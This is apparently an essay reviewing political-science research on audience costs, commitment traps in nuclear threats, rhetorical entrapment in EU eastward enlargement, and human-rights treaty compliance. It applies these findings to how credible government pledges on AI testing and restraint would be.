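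The calculation assumes that *i* is the same in both directions. That assumption is false if the wording explanation is right, and we can't tell from the four numbers whether it is. But if the assumption holds, the failed replication can be read differently. If there was no gap between the two presidents who sent troops, then *i* = *b*, and half of the penalty for backing out was for inconsistency. The public of 2021 may have disliked the broken promise and the threat equally.

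A comparison with a president who had said nothing would avoid this difficulty. Levy and colleagues noted that voters might respond differently to a president who kept silent and then used force, but none of their groups read about one. This is the relevant comparison for AI, because a government that doesn't promise to test its models usually says nothing about testing. These experiments therefore don't show how much worse voters think of a government that promised tests and skipped them than of one that skipped them without promising them.

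Voters may also be punishing incompetence. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs*, argued that the stories in earlier experiments also mixed this up with inconsistency. In their view, people judge a leader's competence by how the crisis turned out. A president who threatens an invader and then lets the invasion succeed has visibly failed, and would look bad even to someone who didn't care about consistency. A threat against North Korea would be different, according to *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Large majorities of Americans would rather avoid conflict with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so a president who threatened it and backed down would seem no less competent than one who had never made a threat. The North Korean leadership could work this out and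 disregard the threat.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, accept that the usual comparison merges the penalties for inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence. They point out that this doesn't matter for some purposes, since a leader deciding whether to retreat cares how much support he would lose, whatever the reason. The reason does matter when the results are applied to another subject. A pledge of restraint in AI threatens nobody, so the penalty for belligerence doesn't apply. Whether voters punish incompetence depends on what happens afterwards. If a government breaks a promise to test a model and the model causes a disaster, voters will have plenty of reason to punish it. If nothing visible goes wrong, only the penalty for inconsistency remains, and the experiments disagree about that penalty.

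### People who have already made up their minds

In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2012) studied whether audiences care more about leaders keeping their word or about the policy itself. He asked survey participants about a leader who breaks an international trade agreement, and took into account their existing views on trade. People often have settled views on this subject because their jobs or politics depend on trade.

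People with strong views on trade judged the leader mostly by whether they liked the policy. Learning that the policy broke an agreement changed their opinion little. People without a firm view reacted much more strongly to the breach.

The total penalty therefore depends on how many people are undecided. In an invented example, 70 percent of voters have firm views on selling advanced chips to a rival, and a broken promise lowers their approval by 2 points, while it lowers approval among the other 30 percent by 30 points. Overall approval falls by about 10 points (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4). If a long public argument leaves only 10 percent undecided, the same breach lowers overall approval by about 5 points. Chaudoin's result is awkward because the voters most likely to punish a broken promise for its own sake are those who have thought least about the subject, and they are also the least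 likely to hear about the breach. Through a public debate, more people learn that the government broke its word, but they also find reasons to care about something other than the promise.

Many voters probably have no firm opinion on testing frontier models, so a broken promise about it would matter to them if somebody pointed it out. American leadership in AI may be more like trade, since many people have a view on whether their country should be ahead. If Chaudoin's result carries over, they will judge a president on whether the country seems to be ahead, and his earlier pledge will matter little.

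### Whether party loyalty cancels the penalty

Firm political views often come from party loyalty. If a president's supporters forgive him everything and his opponents already disapprove of him, nobody is left to impose an audience cost. Donald Trump, who had said that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters, seemed the president most likely to escape one.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect*, tested this during the presidential transition after the 2016 election. Respondents judged a leader who made a threat and then backed down. Some read that the leader was Trump, some that it was Barack Obama, and some only that it was "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and the public punished leaders who backed down regardless of party.

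This is encouraging for audience cost theory, but Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents had no record of presidential threats and retreats to judge him by. A few months later, in April 2017, he ordered air strikes on Syria after years of tweeting against them. Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in the *Washington Post* that his supporters didn't care about the reversal. Trump was backing in, so this fits the milder or absent penalty that other researchers found for such reversals. It doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of equal punishment for backing out.

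Trager and Lynn Vavreck ran two large experiments on representative samples of Americans and found that cues from the parties also strongly affected how much support a president lost by backing down. They measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. Tomz had shown that presidents lose support when they back down, but not whether they lose more than they would by fighting. A threat ties a president's hands only if backing down loses more support than fighting.

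In these experiments, the same president made and broke the promise. But in the American turn away from international cooperation on AI, Biden's administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and Trump's declined to sign the Paris statement. Voters who punish a leader for inconsistency have little reason to punish a successor who never made the promise, and some may have elected him to drop it. Voters who care about what other countries think of American promises might still object, since foreign governments dealt with the United States and not with one president. In Tomz's survey, concern for the country's reputation was the most common reason for disapproving. None of the experiments described so far varied who had made the promise, so they can't show how much of that concern remains when a new president takes office.

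We also learn little from them about countries without competitive elections. Takei and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people in China and Russia also disapprove of empty threats. They raised the possibility that this disapproval would do little to make a leader's threats credible without regular competitive elections, but the Americans they surveyed found a dictator's threat about as credible as an elected leader's.

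### A good enough excuse

Voters seem to share Kissinger's view that a non-binding promise holds only while the circumstances behind it last. In the other two groups of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, respondents read that the president had changed course after receiving new information about whether involvement was in the American interest, and that military experts agreed with the change.

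| Reversal | Approved, no reason given | Approved, new information | Approved if the president had kept his word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 51% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 53% |

A president who broke a promise of restraint but gave an excuse was exactly as popular as one who kept it. A president who dropped a threat had higher approval than if he had carried it out, and 14 points higher than if he had never made it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a weaker version of this pattern in 2012, when 39 percent approved of a president who backed down citing new information, compared with 33 percent for one who stayed out from the start. That difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

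The excuse helped the president who backed out far more than the one who backed in. This may be partly because people seem to assume that a leader who goes to war after promising not to must have learned something serious. Levy and colleagues found that, among respondents who had read no explanation, those judging a president who backed into a war were 8 points more likely to think he had received new information than those judging one who backed out. If voters make the same assumption about a government that breaks a promise of restraint on AI, that government may not need to explain itself.

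Weaker excuses can also reduce the penalty. In the experiment on Trump and Obama, either president could do this by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him. The effect is not limited to Americans. In *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao found that a Japanese government could use several kinds of justification to reduce the penalty for backing down after another state had already seized something.

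Governments that want to abandon an AI pledge can usually find a reason. A rival may have released a stronger model, or engineers may have concluded that the promised tests don't measure anything useful. Some of these reasons will be true, and keeping the promise anyway might be a mistake. Voters are sensible to accept good reasons, but if they can't tell good reasons from bad ones, their willingness to accept reasons weakens any promise.

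The experiments probably make excuses look more effective than they are. Respondents were told as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed with him. A real president would only be claiming this, and opposition politicians and journalists could dispute it. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues gave some people only the new intelligence and others only the experts' view. Either one alone reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more. An excuse based on secret information is easier for a government to obtain than outside experts' agreement, and harder for the public to check.

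## Nuclear threats and the commitment trap

Even if voters forgive broken promises this easily, presidents have sometimes believed that their own statements, including vague ones, left them no choice. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, called the most dangerous version of this problem the commitment trap. A president hints that he might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, the attack comes anyway, and he uses them against his better judgement because he thinks his word is at stake.

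The United States had given up biological and chemical weapons, so it could not answer a biological or chemical attack in kind. It had also promised most countries without nuclear weapons that it would not use its own against them. Officials therefore only hinted at nuclear retaliation. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry said the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", but declined to say what it would be. Officials called this policy calculated ambiguity and hoped it would frighten enemies without committing the president to anything.

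Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that such a hint makes it more damaging for a president to hold back afterwards, because a president who doesn't carry out the threat may find that nobody believes the next warning. In his words, a threat "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment". The threat shouldn't change the enemy's estimates of which American interests are at stake, what damage it could do in return, how tough the president is, or how the world would regard a nuclear strike. The enemy can already make these estimates, and it knows that every president has a reason to exaggerate.

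The extra deterrence and the extra danger therefore have the same source. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without a threat, an enemy has a 20 percent chance of using chemical weapons, and there is a 2 percent chance that the president would respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is 0.4 percent. If a threat halves the chance of a chemical attack to 10 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 20 percent, the chance of nuclear use is 2 percent, five times as high. A threat that halves the chance of attack makes nuclear use more likely whenever it more than doubles the chance of a nuclear response.

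Only a threat that always worked would avoid this trade-off, and Sagan listed several ways a threat could fail against a rational enemy who believed it. The threat might come after the enemy had decided to attack. The enemy might think its attack too small to provoke a nuclear reply, or hope that Washington would blame another country. Sagan worried most about accidents, which nuclear threats could make more likely. A government that fears a nuclear strike on its capital may authorise officers in the field to use chemical weapons without further orders. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein told visiting American senators that he had given his air base and missile commanders such instructions in case Israel attacked Iraq with an atomic bomb. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis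 asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

### What Bush threatened in 1991

Supporters of calculated ambiguity usually pointed to the Gulf War as proof that it worked. At Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush secretly ruled out using nuclear weapons, even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. On 9 January 1991 he wrote to Saddam that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker told the Iraqi foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance and that "we have the means to exact it". Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible.

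Iraq never used the weapons, and Iraqi officials later said the nuclear threat was the reason. Sagan doubted this explanation. Bush's letter had included the same warning about terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq did both anyway. Baker had also said plainly that the United States would remove the Iraqi regime if it launched a chemical attack, which may have worried Saddam more. And saying that Saddam had spared Iraqis a nuclear holocaust probably sounded better in Baghdad than saying he had saved himself.

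Because no chemical attack came, the war didn't test the trap either. Bush's secret decision suggests that a president can make a vague threat without feeling bound by it, although nobody knows whether he would have kept to that decision if a chemical attack had killed thousands of American soldiers. The war did make the problem harder for his successors, because Bush and Baker later revealed in their memoirs that they had not intended to use nuclear weapons. A later president who relied on the same hints would look like another bluffer, and would be tempted to threaten more openly.

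Other officials also found it hard to stay vague. During the war Lieutenant General Walter Boomer said the answer to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made it up. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters it was now policy that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The actual policy did not include this commitment. Sagan thought these slips mattered because the trap depends on what a president believes allies and enemies have heard, regardless of what he meant.

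### Asking the American public

Political scientists tested part of Sagan's argument in an experiment on 1,001 American adults, published in 2023. Respondents read a social media message from a fictional President Smith about intelligence that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. The message contained no threat, a vague threat, or an explicitly nuclear one. In the scenario, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons two days later, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president then announced either a nuclear or a non-nuclear military response, and respondents rated his handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale.

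| Message before the attack | What the president said | Approval if he then used only non-nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | Reported the intelligence | The baseline |
| Vague threat | The response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating", with all military options open | No measurable difference from the baseline (p = 0.627) |
| Explicit threat | The US would strike back with its "powerful nuclear arsenal" | Lower than after the vague threat (p < 0.001) |

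A p-value of 0.627 means that if the vague threat had no effect at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 63 percent of the time. So respondents did not detectably penalize the president who hinted at nuclear weapons and then held back, but they did penalize the one who named them and then held back. Among people who had read the vague threat, the president also did worse if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't (p < 0.001), so the pressure from these voters was towards restraint. Neither kind of threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike themselves.

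People seem to have understood the president's hint without holding him to it. In a follow-up with 151 respondents, expectations of a nuclear response were only slightly higher after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The follow-up was small enough that it could have missed a real difference, and the main comparison, with about 160 people per message, could have missed a small penalty for the vague threat.

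Even when the president in the story backed down, he attacked North Korea with conventional weapons, because the researchers thought it unrealistic that an American president would ignore 650 dead soldiers. Susan Martin had argued against Sagan in 2001 that a state's reputation suffers when it fails to punish an attack, and that the choice of weapon matters much less. The experiment supports her argument for vague threats but not for explicit ones, where people penalised the president for not using nuclear weapons.

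The experiment surveyed only voters, so it didn't test a large part of Sagan's argument, which also concerned allies and enemies. The researchers warned that presidents may believe in a domestic penalty that voters wouldn't impose, and may act on that belief. Such a mistaken belief would be enough to create a trap, and no survey of the public could rule it out. Surveys of officials would be a better test.

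### How often leaders tie their hands

Sagan's best evidence that presidents think this way is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American intelligence found them in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. General Maxwell Taylor argued that American credibility in Berlin and everywhere else depended on a response, and Kennedy agreed. Days later he made a broader threat, promising full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba.

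Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that the warning had mattered much in the same crisis. Before anyone had announced the missiles, 70 percent of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba. A Republican senator had been publicising rumours of Soviet deployments, and Kennedy's national security adviser later said that the September warning was a response to domestic politics. Under that much pressure, Kennedy would have struggled to accept the missiles even if he had kept quiet. The warning also did not commit him to a particular response. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the administration had never said it would invade: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

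The two accounts are partly compatible. Kennedy's warning seems to have helped rule out inaction, and its vague wording let him choose the mildest response that still counted as action. We can't tell from the record whether he would have done the same without the warning.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in other crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They picked the cases that should have suited the theory best, and the clearest threat was in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France demanded that Egyptian forces withdraw from the canal within twelve hours and let British and French troops in. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed airfields, landed a small force and then pulled out when the United States threatened Britain's finances.

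Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had thus failed to carry out an unmistakable ultimatum. But the public had never wanted an ultimatum. In September, 49 percent opposed threatening to occupy the canal and 34 percent supported it. Just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Critics attacked him for using force at all, or for lying about secret cooperation with Israel. Hardly anybody complained that Britain hadn't done what it said it would.

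The public punished Jimmy Carter during the Iran hostage crisis, but the timing suggests that it was for being weak rather than for abandoning a threat. In March 1980, 60 percent of Americans already thought that the United States should have taken stronger action to free the diplomats held in Tehran. Carter didn't make his clearest threat of military action until April.

India's border dispute with China is the case that looks most like a trap. In 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to Beijing, and the Indian press and parliament were furious at China. Nehru is said to have told a colleague that if he gave up the disputed land he would "no longer be Prime Minister of India". India fought China in 1962 and lost. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that Nehru was trapped by passions he had aroused. Snyder and Borghard replied that public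 interest had died down by the time he ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, and that he had wanted a hard line throughout, so he had locked himself into a course he would have taken anyway.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would commit them, that opponents pay little attention to such statements when leaders do make them, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended.

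Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objected that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders have no reason to avoid clear commitments unless they would be penalized for breaking them, and if they would be, their opponents would be foolish to ignore it. Slantchev also found examples of the penalty in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco, and when Germany settled for less, the government suffered heavily for the humiliation.

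Slantchev's logic is only partly persuasive, because leaders can have other reasons to be vague. As Slantchev acknowledged, a blunt threat may provoke the other side into attacking or alarm third countries. Snyder and Borghard add that a clear threat would commit a leader in a crisis before he knew how determined the opponent was. Matthew Baum's *Going Private* provides something closer to direct evidence that leaders are cautious about the audience at home. In data on international crises from 1946 to 1994, American presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary when the national interests at stake were modest, unless they were confident of winning a fight. Baum argues that public attention makes a bad outcome more politically damaging for the president, which is a broader concern than being caught in a bluff.

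Archives may never settle whether leaders deliberately use audience costs. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu pointed out that a leader who planned to use public anger as leverage would be unlikely to write that down, since the public might not play its part if it found out. They were ambivalent about audience costs but thought that neither Trachtenberg nor Snyder and Borghard had shown that leaders can't create them. The historical work better supports the narrower claim that leaders rarely make the clear, unconditional threats the theory needs, and usually survive dropping the kind they do make.

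### Getting out of a commitment

Leaders who have said too much can retreat in several ways. Pointing to new information has the most experimental support, in the studies by Levy and colleagues and by Levendusky and Horowitz. In an earlier version of their work, from 2009, Levendusky and Horowitz found that the president's ability to control what the public heard early in the crisis mattered most. When he could shape its view of events, they wrote, "audience costs shrink dramatically". Ronald Reagan's administration relied on new information honestly. It had threatened Nicaragua over a delivery of Soviet fighter aircraft, and dropped the matter when it learned that the aircraft weren't coming.

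Another way out is to do something milder than promised. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that leaders can reduce the penalty by "backing up" to a less aggressive policy, such as air strikes or sanctions in place of an invasion. The nuclear experiment suggests a limit, because the president who had explicitly promised a nuclear strike still lost approval after using a conventional one instead. Tomz similarly found that presidents who made a show of force before backing down lost more support. A substitute may work only when people can see it as a response in its own right, as they could with Kennedy's blockade, which he presented as a first step.

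The rival can also make it easier for a government to concede, which Quek calls "untying hands". At the end of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, so that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had something to show for removing the missiles. Kennedy also promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but insisted on secrecy, because NATO allies might have concluded that he would trade away his commitment to protect them.

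This kind of escape requires a rival that wants the leader to be able to retreat, as Schelling's negotiators did when they helped an opponent reinterpret a pledge. A rival that wanted to see a government humiliated, or to prove to others that the government's promises were worthless, would instead publicise every breach.

### What clear wording adds

Vague wording reduces the penalty for backing down from a promise, which gives others less reason to believe it. Snyder and Borghard argued that a threat likewise provides less leverage if the target can see the loophole in advance. The 2023 experiment fits this argument, since the president could drop his vague threat without penalty.

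Clear wording makes a promise harder to abandon, so a government can trap itself by stating the wrong promise clearly. After Russia made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, some commentators wanted Washington to answer with threats at least as explicit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* warned that if Vladimir Putin then used a nuclear weapon, Joe Biden would be all but forced to respond in kind, or American threats of any sort would lose their value.

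Sagan argued that the United States should commit publicly to a response it would be willing to carry out. He wanted it to say "loudly and often" that it did not need nuclear weapons to punish a chemical or biological attack, and that its conventional retaliation would be "certain, swift, and devastating". He admitted that this would sacrifice some deterrence, but it would commit a president to an action he could live with and give generals a simpler line to repeat. Sagan (2023) was still arguing for replacing calculated ambiguity more than two decades later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*.

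The same choice arises with promises about AI. The Bletchley phrase "as appropriate" can hardly trap a government, but other governments can't rely on it either. If a government promises never to allow the release of a model that fails a particular test, others can check whether it keeps that promise. But if the test turns out to be badly designed, or a rival releases a more dangerous model first, the government must either keep a rule that no longer makes sense or break its word.

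Sagan's approach would be to promise less and say it plainly. For example, a government could promise to run a named set of tests before each release and publish the results within thirty days. It could keep that promise even if it disliked the results, and anyone could see if it didn't. It could also make the promise conditional on a rival publishing its own results. If the rival didn't publish, the government could withdraw without breaking its word or having to argue about what the pledge meant, as it would with a vague one.

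## How professed principles carried the eastward enlargement of the European Union

A president who fears backing down is usually thinking of one recent warning, but other governments can also hold a state to a general principle it professed decades earlier, when professing it required no sacrifice. The standard example of this, called rhetorical entrapment, is the European Union's decision to admit the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. According to Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001), most member governments would rather not have promised membership, but after decades of praising a united Europe they could find no decent way to refuse.

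### Who had reasons to refuse

When communist rule collapsed in 1989, the Union's forerunner, the European Community, had twelve members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to promise membership early to the former communist countries. The other nine tried to put the decision off, and most of them stood to lose money, markets or influence. Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995, also favoured an early promise. The table gives 1996 trade and output figures for eight members.

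| Member | Share of EU exports to the region | Share of EU output | Early promise? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41.2% | 27.4% | For | Trade, and stability near its border |
| Britain | 5.6% | 13.4% | For | Hope that a larger Community would integrate less closely |
| France | 7.4% | 17.8% | Against | Fear that influence would shift towards Germany |
| Italy | 16.1% | 14.1% | Against | Competition for its traditional industries, less attention to the Mediterranean |
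| Spain | 2.0% | 6.8% | Against | Competition for subsidies and in trade |
| Portugal | 0.2% | 1.3% | Against | Competition for subsidies and in trade |
| Ireland | 0.6% | 0.8% | Against | Competition for subsidies and in trade |
| Greece | 1.4% | 1.4% | Against | Competition for subsidies and in trade, priority for Cyprus |

Farm and regional subsidies took up around 80 percent of the Community's budget. The candidates' combined output was 3 percent of the Union's, but their farmland was 44 percent of the Union's. Economists estimated that admitting them under existing rules would require the budget to grow by between a fifth and two thirds.

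The candidates had little to bargain with. The Union accounted for 40 to 65 percent of most candidates' trade, while they made up no more than about 5 percent of its external trade. Germany couldn't force the other members to accept enlargement either, because it traded far more with them than with the East. So the first result, in December 1991, was a set of association agreements that offered closer trade without membership. The agreements freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, which the candidates produced competitively. They described membership as the candidates' goal and avoided calling it the Community's. Schimmelfennig argued that if interests and bargaining power had decided everything, the Union would have stopped at association.

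### Old declarations quoted back

In the treaty that set up the European Economic Community, the founding states called on Europe's other peoples to "join in their efforts" and gave any European state the right to apply. During the Cold War, Western leaders could repeat this at little risk because no Soviet satellite was able to apply. François Mitterrand, who as French president became the most prominent sceptic about enlargement, had once called the existing Community "a second-best option". In December 1989, with communist governments falling, the members' leaders declared at a summit in Strasbourg that their objective was still "overcoming the divisions of Europe".

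None of the declarations after 1989 explicitly promised membership, but the Central and Eastern European governments treated them as if they did. They also pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal largely for political reasons, and had put a clause on future membership into its 1960s agreements with Greece and Turkey. They asked why a country like Hungary should have to pass economic tests first.

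Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the Community. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said in 1990 that its members could not say the eastern countries were part of Europe and then run a club "so exclusive that we won't admit them". Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, criticized governments in 1991 for "making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then blocking trade concessions on Monday.

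Reluctant governments tried several replies. Mitterrand offered the candidates a looser "European Confederation", and others suggested a light form of membership without the expensive policies. The most respectable objection was that admitting more members might stop the existing ones from integrating further, which was also a Community ideal. This failed against Germany and the Commission, which had demanded both enlargement and deeper integration from the start, though it would have worked against Britain, whose Conservative government rather hoped enlargement would stop further integration.

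Governments could also object that the candidates weren't ready, which was true in the early 1990s. But supporters were asking only for a promise of eventual membership, which didn't require the candidates to be ready yet. Governments couldn't credibly question the candidates' sincerity either, because their spokesmen included Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa, who had led the opposition to communist rule.

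### From delay to consent

Supporters of enlargement then asked for small concessions. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland backing their hopes of joining, though it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced his "confidence in the French President's word". That year the Commission went beyond its instructions and wrote into the draft association agreements that the agreements would help the candidates towards membership. No member state formally objected. In 1992 the Commission sent the Lisbon summit a report that treated the candidates' accession as almost settled, and the leaders attached it to their conclusions.

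At Copenhagen in June 1993, the leaders agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they met certain conditions, including stable democracy and a working market economy. Supporters could then present each further step as following from that decision. In March 1998 the Union opened the accession process with ten countries and began detailed negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

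The reluctant governments had not changed their minds and went on fighting over money and trade. Minor trade concessions proved harder to negotiate than the principle of membership, which hardly anybody disputed. In 1997 Belgium, France and Italy declared that the Union had to reform its institutions before enlarging. They were careful to deny that they wanted to block enlargement, and other governments hesitated to sign the declaration for fear of looking hostile to the candidates.

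Voters had little to do with the eastward enlargement. Public support for it was low and falling, and no government risked electoral defeat by opposing it. A government that opposed it risked its standing with the other members, so the penalty differed from an audience cost.

The main weakness in Schimmelfennig's evidence is that he had no access to the governments' internal records and mainly observed that opponents fell silent. A government may also keep quiet about a promise because it won't have to pay for it until years later, and Schimmelfennig accepted that this had made consent easier. The best evidence of embarrassment comes from a memoir by Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, who recalled that the president felt morally awkward while resisting German and Eastern European pressure.

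### Interests as a rival explanation

Other political scientists think that the members simply wanted enlargement. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, argue that leaders promoted it mainly because they expected long-term economic and geopolitical gains, and that the candidates accepted a laborious process because they stood to gain even more. In *EU leverage and national interests in the Balkans* (2013), Vachudova again uses this imbalance to explain why candidates comply with such extensive demands.

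New members usually have to accept unfavourable treaties because they need the deal more than the old members do. This imbalance explains the terms of entry well. It could also explain why Spain or Portugal consented, since each kept a veto until the end and could expect to shift much of the cost onto the newcomers.

The timing is harder to explain by economic interests. A conference on reforming the Union's institutions had left the crucial questions unsettled, so nobody could calculate the costs of enlargement when negotiations opened. The countries that paid most into the budget were resisting higher spending, so the likely losers had no prospect of compensation. The choice of candidates doesn't settle whether principles or interests mattered more. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on liberty, gave all five countries invited to detailed talks its best rating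 for political rights and its second-best for civil liberties. But stable democracies also make better trading partners. Lithuania had the same ratings and received no invitation, because the Commission thought its economy too weak.

The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Professed principles made it hard to refuse membership outright, and bargaining power then determined what the newcomers got. Schimmelfennig later took much the same view, explaining the general decision to enlarge by rhetoric and the terms of accession by bargaining.

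### What entrapment requires

Enlargement did not depend on persuading anyone. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson explained how arguments can work without persuasion in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), and made this the centre of their theory. They argued that researchers can rarely show that an argument changed a politician's beliefs, and don't need to. One side makes a claim in front of a public that both sides care about. If the other side can't find a reply that public would accept, it has to give way, whatever it privately thinks. Their example was the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders asked for equal rights, arguing that they shared the burden of defence. Israeli officials had long praised military service as the mark of a good citizen, so they had no acceptable answer.

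The enlargement case suggests four conditions for this kind of pressure. The government must value its place in some community, and it must have professed a clear principle as a member. Someone must publicly quote that principle against it. And the government must have no equally respectable principle that supports the opposite course.

In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), six political scientists, including Schimmelfennig, assessed how well the theory had held up. One of them, Ulrich Sedelmeier, examined eleven episodes in which a member of the Union or of NATO vetoed a step towards a country's admission. The theory predicts that members will veto only for reasons based on the shared principles, unless they have themselves moved away from those principles. Three episodes fit the theory, four were unclear and four contradicted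 it. For example, Greece and Slovenia were democracies in good standing, but Greece blocked North Macedonia in both organisations because it objected to the country's name, and Slovenia held up Croatia over a sea border.

Schimmelfennig replied that formal vetoes are rare and make a skewed sample, since governments usually express opposition informally and the Union then avoids a vote. He is right about the sample, though correcting for the skew could either strengthen or weaken his argument. He conceded that the Union's long refusal to offer Ukraine any prospect of membership would count against his argument.

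The refusal ended quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine applied five days into the war, and its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told European audiences that his country was defending their values. The Union made Ukraine a candidate within four months, although admitting it would probably cost more than the earlier enlargement. Fear of Russia alone may not explain this decision, since, as Antoaneta Dimitrova points out, the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without offering anything comparable to membership.

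Appeals to democracy did not move the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, who no longer cared what the community thought. In December 2023 he left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open talks with Ukraine, and the Commission released €10.2 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over the rule of law. Schimmelfennig agrees that entrapment fails with such leaders.

Even governments that care about a principle can profess it while arranging matters so that it seldom applies. According to Sandra Lavenex, the European Union has built an ambitious asylum system to protect refugees but has also invested heavily in keeping them from reaching it.

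Publicity may also have become less helpful to enlargement. Schimmelfennig expected more open decision-making to strengthen the pull of shared principles. In the 1990s, governments could largely ignore voters who disliked enlargement. Since then, enlargement has become an issue in national politics, and a leader who would be ashamed to object to it in Brussels may be more afraid of looking soft at home.

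### Promises on human rights

Human-rights treaties allow a test on many more countries, because most governments have ratified several of them and some still torture people. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They graded each state every year from 1, for terror across the whole population, to 5, for secure rule of law. They then tested whether states that had ratified more of the six main United Nations treaties had higher grades, allowing for wealth, democracy, population, trade and the previous year's grade.

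Ratifying states did slightly worse. In the statistical model, each treaty lowered a state's underlying score by 0.069, or about 0.41 for all six. By comparison, being one grade higher the year before raised the score by 1.46. Guatemala ratified its first of these treaties in 1982 and the last by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification can shield a government, because it earns approval abroad and nobody enforces the treaty.

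The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit. In a version of the analysis that allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and left out the previous year's grade, the drop per treaty halved to 0.034 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Reports of abuse have also become more thorough over the decades, which can make governments look worse than their predecessors. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked this for the treaty against torture, using a sample of 15 states, and found no systematic rise in reporting after ratification.

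They did find an improvement where a country's citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Each membership raised the score by 0.0003, so a country with the average number, 495, scored about 0.15 higher than one with none. Activists can use the treaties' principles against any government, including one that never ratified. This result is therefore better evidence that widely accepted principles influence governments than that their own signatures do. Repressive governments may also keep such organisations out, which would account for part of the relationship.

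Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Using statistics and case studies, she found that ratifying human rights treaties led to better practices on average, and she credited people inside the country with a stake in the rights more than the United Nations or foreign governments. The gains appeared mainly in countries with young and unsettled institutions, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some room to do so. Established democracies and autocracies improved much less. Reviewing the book, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) describe the improvements as statistically significant but relatively small, and limited to some of the treaties. They add that countries moving towards democracy might have improved without signing the treaties.

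Simmons disagrees with Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui about the average effect of ratifying treaties, but all three agree that a promise does little unless somebody is free to use it. In Guatemala in 1994, the people with the most reason to quote the treaties were in danger from the government that had signed them.
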